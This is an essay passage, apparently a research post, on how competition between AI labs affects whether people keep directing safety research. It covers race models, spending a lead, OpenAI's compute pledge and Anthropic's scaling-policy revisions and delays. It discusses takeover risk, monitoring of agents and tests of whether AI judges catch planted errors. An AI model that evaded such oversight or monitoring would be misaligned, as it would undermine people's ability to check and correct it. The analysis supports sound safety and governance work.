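Keeping humans in charge of safety research can therefore cause a race if it slows the research down. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, pacing is possible when λ is at least 0.5. If human judges halve the speed of safety research, g falls to 0.25 and λ must be at least 0.75. At a λ of 0.6, two firms that could have paced together with fast safety research will now race. A firm that waits for safety gives up more when the research is slow, so each firm has more to gain by going ahead. In this model, human direction helps only if it makes the findings reliable enough to offset the lost speed, for example because half of the automated findings were wrong.

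Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh find in both of their papers that information about rivals usually helps, because the firms in their models can respond during the race. If a lab can hide its progress for months, it can build a lead before anyone reacts, so its rivals have less reason to trust it. *Racing to Ruin* also finds that when firms can quickly see that a rival has stopped for good, each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first, and in some cases an early stop becomes harder before it becomes easier as monitoring improves. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster strikes.

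In some models, labs race even when the risk is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which players race even though they expect a net loss, because coming second would be worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same in markets above a certain size. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the danger depends only on the leading firm, so the leader can remove the danger by stopping, until the other firm catches up. A lab with several equally strong rivals is in a worse position, because the danger from the others would remain if it stopped.

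### How well the assumptions fit real labs

These models assume a single winner, which is doubtful. OpenAI could cancel a release and carry on with the next model, which would make no sense if the race ended as soon as one lab won. Askell and colleagues point out that AI may be a race to stay ahead that never ends, and that companies often do well by entering a market second. The assumption becomes more realistic if recursive self-improvement turns a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one. Human judges would also delay a lab most in that situation, so these models may be more useful for the years that matter most, even if they describe the present poorly.

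A one-off model also leaves out that labs can revise their level of oversight every month and react to each other, which makes promises and retaliation possible. But oversight is easier to reduce than to restore. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation may leave companies with fewer human researchers, who could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code they need to find errors. A lab that automated its safety research for a year might then be unable to put people back in charge, even if its rivals agreed to do the same. A one-off model may therefore fit the decision to automate better than the monthly revisions suggest.

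Labs don't always have to give up speed for safety either, since honest models sell better and people can do some of their judging while experiments run. The rule that the highest c − s wins also wrongly treats every step away from human direction as equally valuable. In the earlier bottleneck example, cutting the human share of research from 30% to 10% sped it up by a factor of less than three, while removing the last 10% sped it up by a further factor of almost six. A lab under pressure gains most by removing the last few people, so a compromise in which every lab keeps a little human judgement is less stable than the model implies.

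The models differ most from reality in that labs can't see how much oversight their rivals keep. A lab can estimate a rival's capability from the AI systems it releases, but can't tell whether the rival's reviewers read the results or just approve them. Rivals might therefore treat a lab as if it had automated its safety research even when it has kept people in charge.

### Conditions for keeping people in charge

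The two-lab example gives a general condition. Let O be the odds that an automated lab beats a human-directed one, and D the proportion by which full automation lowers the chance of a good outcome. With enmity e, both labs keeping people in charge is an equilibrium when:

D ≥ (e/2)(1 − 1/O)

A lab will keep people in charge even if its rival automates when:

D ≥ e(O − 1) / (2 + e(O − 1))

Gan's main example supplies a link between delay and odds, in which a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5. With enmity at 1, the conditions become:

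| Delay that human direction causes | Odds for the automated lab | Smallest D if the rival also keeps people in charge | Smallest D if the rival automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.08 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 3 months | 1.25 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 30% | 42% |
| 2 years | 6.0 | 42% | 72% |

For a delay of one to three months, the rival's choice hardly matters. Whatever its rival does, a lab should keep people in charge if it believes automation would cut the chance of a good outcome by 20%, and should automate if it believes the cut would be 2%. Trust becomes important when the delay is long. With a one-year delay, labs that put D between 30% and 42% are in a stag hunt, and each will do what it expects the other to do.

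More competitors make the condition harder to meet. For a one-year delay, the 30% rises to about 40% with three labs and 47% with five. Less enmity makes it easier to meet, and at an enmity of 0.5 the figures in the third column halve. A lab whose leaders count the harm to everyone, not just the company, would also accept a longer delay than the table implies.

Gan fitted the odds behind these thresholds to a scenario, so the pattern is more trustworthy than any single number. The thresholds apply only if a lab's releases wait for human judges and D is positive. If human-directed research falls so far behind that it no longer describes the models in use, automation might not lower the chance of a good outcome, and a lab would then have no safety reason to keep people in charge.

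Labs act on their own estimate of D, which may fall for bad reasons. For example, automated research that produces high scores and papers with confident conclusions will make automation look safer whether or not it is. The delay from human oversight also grows as AI gets faster, so a policy that is an equilibrium when oversight adds a month could stop being one when it adds a year, even if labs' views of the danger haven't changed.

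## Spending a lead to keep human judgement

A lab that is ahead of its rivals can work more slowly than they do for a while and still be ahead. Its lead is the time its closest rival would need to match its current abilities. A lab with a three-month lead could stop all its research today and stay ahead for three months. If keeping people in charge slows its research without stopping it, the lead lasts longer.

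### How long a lead lasts

Call the lead L, in months, and let r be the lab's speed as a fraction of its rival's. Each month the rival makes one month of progress and the lab makes r, so the gap closes by 1 − r. The lead is gone after:

time = L / (1 − r)

For a lead of three months, this gives:

| Lab's speed relative to its rival (r) | How long the lead lasts | Progress the lab makes meanwhile, in months of work at the rival's speed |
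|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 months | 27 |
| 0.8 | 15 months | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 3 |
| 0 | 3 months | 0 |

In every row, the lab takes three months longer over its work than the rival would have. A lab with a lead of L months can therefore use up to L months of delay in total, however it spreads them out. In the earlier example, waiting for human reviewers put the lab another month behind with each model, so a three-month lead would last for three models.

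A lab doesn't know exactly how far ahead it is, because it can't see what its rivals haven't released. A lab that moves at half its rival's speed and thinks it is three months ahead expects to stay in front for six months. If it is actually one month ahead, the rival will pass it after two months.

A lab's lead shrinks quickly when a rival automates its research. Suppose two labs work at the same pace, three months apart, until the one behind automates and becomes five times faster. Each month it now makes five months of progress at the old pace, while the leader still makes one. The gap therefore closes by four months every month, and the rival catches up in about three weeks.

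Even a leader that speeds up as much as its rival loses most of its lead in calendar time. If both labs become five times faster, a three-month lead shrinks to 18 days, because the rival can do the same work in a fifth of the time. Agents could still do a great deal of safety research in 18 days, but human reviewers would read no faster than before.

### How far apart the labs are

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote in November that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart." Amodei runs one of these labs, but he was explaining why a six-week delay was a large sacrifice, and a small gap between labs makes the sacrifice look larger. The figure is at least plausible. Parrack estimates that setbacks delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, which suggests that a few accidents can use up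 a typical lead.

Rivals can also close a gap without repeating the leader's work. When a researcher changes jobs or describes a method in public, other labs learn which idea worked and can skip the ones that failed. They can also train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, as soon as the stronger model is on sale.

*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have less to copy. Those figures suggest that a follower with nobody to copy moves at roughly a third to two thirds of its usual speed.

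This helps a leader that slows down, because its imitators slow down too. A leader three months ahead that slowed to half its rival's usual speed would keep its lead for six months if the rival copied nothing, and for twelve if half of the rival's speed came from copying. But an American lab that slowed down alone would benefit less, because its rivals could copy the other leading labs.

Theft can quickly end a lead. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if labs soon trained an AI able to replace their human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and might get the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights can run the model without developing it. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that a country could end up with a larger lead if it slowed capabilities research and sped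 up its security work. The same reasoning applies to a lab, since extra months of progress help it little if someone else can steal the results.

### Promises and plans that rely on a lead

A leading lab could gain time if the lab behind it stopped competing. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means AI that can do most valuable work better than people. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

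If the second lab kept such a promise, the leader would only have to stay ahead of the third. If its rivals were three and six months behind, its usable lead would double from three months to six, and it would also gain the second lab's staff and chips. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and would have decided for itself whether the other project was careful enough to deserve its help, which a company about to lose a race is poorly placed to judge.

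In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the parts of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI no longer promised to step aside. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a protected lead, because a lab that has a year to be careful also holds power that nobody can match during that year.

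In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If OpenAI had accepted a forecast in the upper part of that range and trusted the leading lab, the old promise in its Charter would have required it to stop competing.

Other plans depend on the leader's own restraint. Greenblatt sorts plans for reducing the risk from misaligned AI from A to D by how much time developers will spend, with the most in Plan A. The AI Futures Project uses similar labels:

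- AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a Plan A in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a forecast.
- Plan B is for the case where China refuses a deal and seems determined to race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the United States should then develop AI as slowly as it can without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.
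- In Plan C, a single responsible company is in front. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that its leaders will take very costly steps to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months.

Plan D leaves the least time of the four plans. Plan C is the relevant case for one lab acting alone. The lab has to be careful while staying ahead of everyone less careful, and its leaders have to give up that lead just when it is most valuable. A lab can always justify moving faster now by claiming that it will use its lead later. Amodei rejects that reading of Anthropic's strategy, and writes that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. However, Plan C works only if a company like Anthropic is in front.

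### Anthropic's experiment

In November 2026 Anthropic began giving up some of whatever lead it had. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz reports that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

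*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists further steps by Anthropic. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

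The AI Futures Project uses a forecasting model to estimate what such steps achieve. The model estimates how much training computation, adjusted for better algorithms, an AI would need to replace a lab's programmers, then simulates how automation speeds up later research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says the training computation estimate can come from the length of coding tasks AI completes, how much AI speeds up engineers, or the revenue AI earns.

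The results depend on two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Anthropic's step | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to the Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
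| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general |

The pretraining delay has such a small effect because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their algorithms until January and then start pretraining with better methods than they had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

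Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that during each wait researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from much more powerful AI. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

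Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", whereas Lifland's model converts it to a delay of less than three days. Both can be right because they measure different things. If its next model goes on sale six weeks late, Anthropic may lose about half of a three-month commercial lead. But the date at which AI becomes dangerous may hardly move, because it depends on research that continues during the delay. A lab can therefore give up much of its commercial lead and gain very little extra time for safety research before the dangerous models arrive.

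Investors did not seem to mind that the plan would slow Anthropic's research. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and some buyers may have noticed how small the slowdown would be.

The forecasts could be well off. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of reaching that speedup by November below 4%. If the forecasts underestimate how much AI speeds up progress, waiting periods could do more than the estimates suggest. The AI Futures Project expects a related rule, which would allow only older models in AI research, to have larger effects when progress is fast, because each new model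 then matters more for building the next.

Anthropic's safety and security teams may use a new model during the 14 days, so they have a better tool than their colleagues in capabilities research. That could help safety research keep up, but it doesn't keep people in charge. Under this rule, Anthropic could let a new model choose safety projects and judge their results on its first day, when staff know least about its faults. And if safety work includes projects that advance safety and capabilities equally, the wait will cover much less of the company's research.

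### What the time would have to buy

According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei wrote in his September essay that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. On either view, a lead of a few months is far too short, and the 14-day wait would gain about one month. A lab that uses up its lead has to choose useful work it can finish in that time.

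It is also hard to decide when to spend a lead. The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late in the process, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with alignment. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that pausing before the critical period may not add time during it, and may even reduce it. The paper recommends limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen as it learns more. But the AI Futures Project warns that waiting could mean missing the right moment, because governments could change their minds, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that it has reached the first one. An early slowdown also gives people practice and sets a precedent.

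The case for waiting is weaker if people will do the judging. When both labs became five times faster, the three-month lead shrank to 18 days. That would still allow as much automated research as before, but only a fifth as much human review. A lab that plans to rely on AI judgement can therefore save its lead for later, but one that plans to rely on people should use much of it early, even though the models they study will then be less like the dangerous ones.

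Routine review is a poor use of a lead. After people have carefully studied three models, the lead is gone, and the fourth model needs just as much work. It would be better to use the time for work that still helps afterwards, such as improving security or developing a new test for deception. Better security protects whatever lead remains, and agents can run the test on every later model without taking much of a reviewer's time.

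The most valuable project might be to find out which decisions AI can safely make. The lab could take several hundred finished safety studies, plant serious errors in some, and have people and AI systems judge them separately. If the AI systems caught the errors in experimental code but missed errors in how the studies defined deception, people could stop checking the code and spend their time on definitions. There would then be evidence for reducing the human share of the work, and human direction would slow the lab less.

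Extra staff could make a short delay more useful. If 100 people worked on safety for the six weeks of Anthropic's pretraining delay, they would do 600 weeks of work, which would take one person more than eleven years. Newcomers would need time to learn, and not all of the 100 would judge research. But moving staff to safety may do more for human judgement than the delay, because they will still be there when it ends.

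A lab can also use its lead to build AI in safer but less efficient ways. The AI Futures Project suggests designs whose reasoning people can read, resource-intensive monitoring of agents inside the lab, and a named person with the power to withdraw a model that misbehaves. These measures would slow every later model too, so a lead could make up for the delay only for a while. In an example with made-up numbers, the group supposes that unrestrained development carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that rules limiting the risk while keeping the United States ahead of China would cut this to about 40%. That would be a large improvement, but the remaining risk would still be terrible.

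Plan C includes deciding when to pause and when to hand over to AI. People stay in charge partly so that someone other than the AI can decide whether it is ready. The test of AI judges could supply much of the evidence, but it might show that the AI is not ready. A lab with a three-month lead that spent eleven weeks on the test would have two weeks left to fix its AI judges, persuade its rivals to wait, or accept second place.

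## What became of OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment research

A lab that plans to be careful later can say so publicly now, so that it will lose some trust if it drops the plan. OpenAI did this in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Ten months later it dissolved the main team doing that research.

### What OpenAI promised

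OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. It reasoned that people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so AI would have to help. The pledge was therefore not a promise to keep people in charge of safety research, and OpenAI might have handed more of that work to AI if it had kept the pledge in full. But a lab that promised to keep people in charge would face similar pressure, because it would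 also be giving up something it could use to compete.

OpenAI did not say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but was not yet using, when the research would get its share, or who would decide. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. Readers could easily take the promise to be larger than it was. The South China Morning Post, for example, left out the words "to date", which made it sound as if OpenAI might set aside a fifth of all the computing power it acquired over the four years.

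*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody had explained to the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

### How the team ran short of chips

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller amount through the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing power between budgets, but senior staff routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a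 weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI was already falling short of its pledge while Sutskever, one of its most powerful people, was still there to defend it.

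Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to OODA Loop, he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and said they had reached a "breaking point". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members into other research, a change Goldman (2024) also reported. By August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

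Most of the evidence about the refusals comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. But Leike confirmed part of the account under his own name, and even the source who disputed the timing agreed that the team had received far less than 20%.

### OpenAI's side, and what it has done since

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. This is a reasonable view, and a company that changes its mind about what works should be able to reassign its computing power. But the change doesn't explain why the team's requests had failed for months before it.

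In a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, American senators asked OpenAI how it would meet the 20% commitment or, if it wouldn't, what share of its computing power it was giving to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was still honouring the commitment and had always meant it for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman made the same point in a post on August 1, 2024, which NDTV reproduced. He referred to 20% of "the computing resources", without mentioning that the pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

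OpenAI is right that it never promised all the chips to the Superalignment team. But in its 2023 announcement, it dedicated the chips to aligning superintelligence and described this as additional to its work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts ordinary product safety towards the 20%, it has made the promise much easier to keep. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could have spent almost nothing on the research so far without breaking the literal promise.

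By 2026 OpenAI was giving up more for safety, at least for a time. After the Hugging Face attack, it put its largest planned training run on hold, and its new monitoring system increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20%, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The company said it would not pass the cost on to customers. Monitoring agents is different from researching how to align them, so it is a coincidence that this figure matches the 20% of computing power OpenAI had pledged to alignment research.

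Wallstreetcn's *RSI真的来了*, a rather dramatic Chinese summary of Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), reports that OpenAI held back an advance in mathematics to leave computing power for automated alignment research. If so, OpenAI gave alignment research the kind of priority for computing power that it used to deny the Superalignment team. But OpenAI's managers still set that priority, and they could change it next quarter.

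In his essay, Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defensive systems. Kahn noted that this argument is hard to square with Pachocki's hope for a slowdown. A manager who accepts it can move chips from alignment to capabilities research and call both uses safety. The summary of the essay in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a promise that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary and a warning that it can't solve the problem alone.

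In November OpenAI began a pilot with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI) describes it as independent evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo 2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, has also joined its board (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These are real changes, but they don't show how much computing power alignment research has received since 2023.

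### How a fifth can shrink to less than 1%

Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its capacity then tripled every year. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on computing has grown at roughly that rate. The table applies the three interpretations the team considered, each based on the original 100 units.

| Year | Total capacity | Share if alignment gets 20 units every year | Share if it gets 5 units every year | Share if it gets 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
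|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A reader who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing would expect 800 units over the four years. Under the two smaller interpretations, OpenAI would owe 20. Delivering those 20 units would take ten weeks of its computing in the first year but less than three days in the fourth. A company that wanted to keep the promise with the smallest share of its computing would therefore wait until the fourth year.

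Better algorithms would let researchers do more with the same 20 units in the fourth year than in the first. But experiments on the newest models would also need more computing power. If one such experiment took 1 unit in the first year and its requirements grew as fast as total capacity, it would take 27 units in the fourth. That is more than the entire annual allowance, which would have covered 20 such experiments in the first year.

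Actual growth could be faster or slower. In a later letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren put the company's spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years and noted a deal to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. Whatever the exact rate, the phrase "secured to date" fixed the size of the pledge just before an enormous expansion.

### Why the pledge did not bind

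OpenAI set its budgets every quarter but had four years to meet its pledge. In any one quarter, a manager could refuse the alignment team's request without breaking the pledge, because there was still time to make up for it. After repeated refusals, the team lost its leaders and OpenAI dissolved it, so the people with the strongest claim to the computing power could no longer request it.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check how much computing power the team was getting. The public found out because staff took the risk of talking to reporters. According to Kahn, people who left OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. This gave the people who knew most about the pledge good reason to keep quiet. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it.

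The only penalty for breaking the pledge was embarrassment, which did not grow with the value of the chips. Suppose a lab expects to lose $200 million in goodwill if it breaks such a promise. It does better to keep its word when the promised chips could earn $50 million in products, but not once demand for AI has grown enough for them to earn $500 million. The pressure on OpenAI grew in this way after 2023, as customers wanted more AI and each new model needed more chips. There is also little sign that breaking the pledge did OpenAI lasting commercial harm, since two years later it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above a trillion dollars.

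OpenAI also got nothing from its rivals in return for its pledge. If it had set aside a fifth of its chips for alignment research, they could still have used all of theirs to compete. In the race models, a lab that slows down alone suffers most of the disadvantage but gets only part of the safety benefit. A one-sided promise doesn't change this unless the lab would lose a lot by breaking it, or rivals respond by taking more care.

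### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic made a broader promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

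Anthropic's commitment to pause had an exception from the start. At first the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a rival had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the American government to act. Many people still took the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

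In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a government from stealing a model, are now recommendations to the industry.

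Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Williams and Freund report another reason, that the old policy encouraged Anthropic not to admit a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

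The part of the policy on automated research shows how strong that incentive could become. The old rules required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with one that applies when AI doubles the overall rate of AI progress, and even then the policy only recommends the full safety argument. Judging by METR's October estimate, Anthropic may already be close to the new threshold, though METR used a different baseline and did not attribute all of the increase to AI.

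Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a model powerful enough to automate the work of top research teams, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. It makes no similar promise for when a careless rival is close behind. That situation may be the most likely one, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It is also when a lab would be most tempted to stop having people judge its safety research.

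### Whether it helps to revise a promise openly

Williams and Freund were unhappy with the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it formally and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option. When Anthropic dropped the promise, it added other measures, including public safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. If the report relies on the argument that rivals create the same risks anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, must approve it.

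Anthropic's staff could read the new policy, object to it or leave, and legislators learned that they shouldn't count on a lab to pause alone. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, had to infer from repeated refusals that it wouldn't get the computing power it had been promised. Anthropic has also said that it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

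Openness matters less to a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic will hold back when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The rival learns that a careful lab dropped such a commitment before it was tested. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that its risk reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances.

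A lab can also be careful without promising to be. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it delayed pretraining its next model. But staff and rivals can't plan on a pause, because Anthropic may choose not to.

### What a pledge to keep humans in charge would need

A lab's promise that "people will direct our safety research" would be as easy to reinterpret as OpenAI's phrase "compute we've secured to date." The lab could instead promise that a named researcher will spend at least two hours on every result that changes how it trains a model, and will write down why the result is convincing. The total hours would then grow with the amount of research, so the promise could not shrink as OpenAI's did.

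A promised share of computing power would also grow with the lab. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Under the rules Gan tested, a lab loses little by committing early to a constant share for safety, even before anyone knows how productive the research will be, unless safety work also advances capabilities. When the chips would otherwise serve customers, it is better in the model to devote more of them to safety early, whereas a deadline four years away encourages a lab to wait. But a lab could give a fifth of its chips to safety research and let AI make every decision about that research, so a pledge to keep humans in charge has to cover people's time as well.

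The lab would also need a rule for when reviewers fall behind, such as a promise not to start training its next model until they have caught up. This would stop managers from postponing reviews, and the penalty for delay would grow as models became more valuable. Timing matters more for human judgement than for chips, because a review that comes after training can't keep a bad method out of the model.

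Someone other than the managers who want to go faster would have to enforce the rule. Anthropic's trust has some of the necessary powers. Since April 2026, it has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the board only has to consult the trust when it changes the policy, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A pledge would be harder to drop if changes required the trust's consent and six months' notice. An outside auditor could also check how the lab used its chips, though that alone would not show whether anyone had read the results.

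The lab would still have to decide what to promise if its rivals automate. A rival's choice matters most when human direction causes a long delay, so the lab could promise the quicker reviews unconditionally and make the slower ones depend on what its rivals do. It should write down in advance what evidence would release it from the slower reviews and let the trust judge that evidence, because managers under pressure will easily believe that a rival has already stopped checking.

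## Pressure from governments to go faster

A strong trust can stop a lab's managers from dropping a promise, but it has little power over a government that wants the lab to move faster. The United States government buys AI, controls exports of the chips that labs run on, and can exclude a company from defence work. No government has publicly ordered a lab to automate its safety research. The best evidence of how a government treats a lab that refuses its demands is a dispute over how the American military could use Anthropic's models.

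### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and spying on Americans en masse. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the next steps from the later court opinion:

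- On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept the new term by February 27.
- On February 26, Anthropic refused.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The department also objected that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and a Pentagon official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". It also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

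Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

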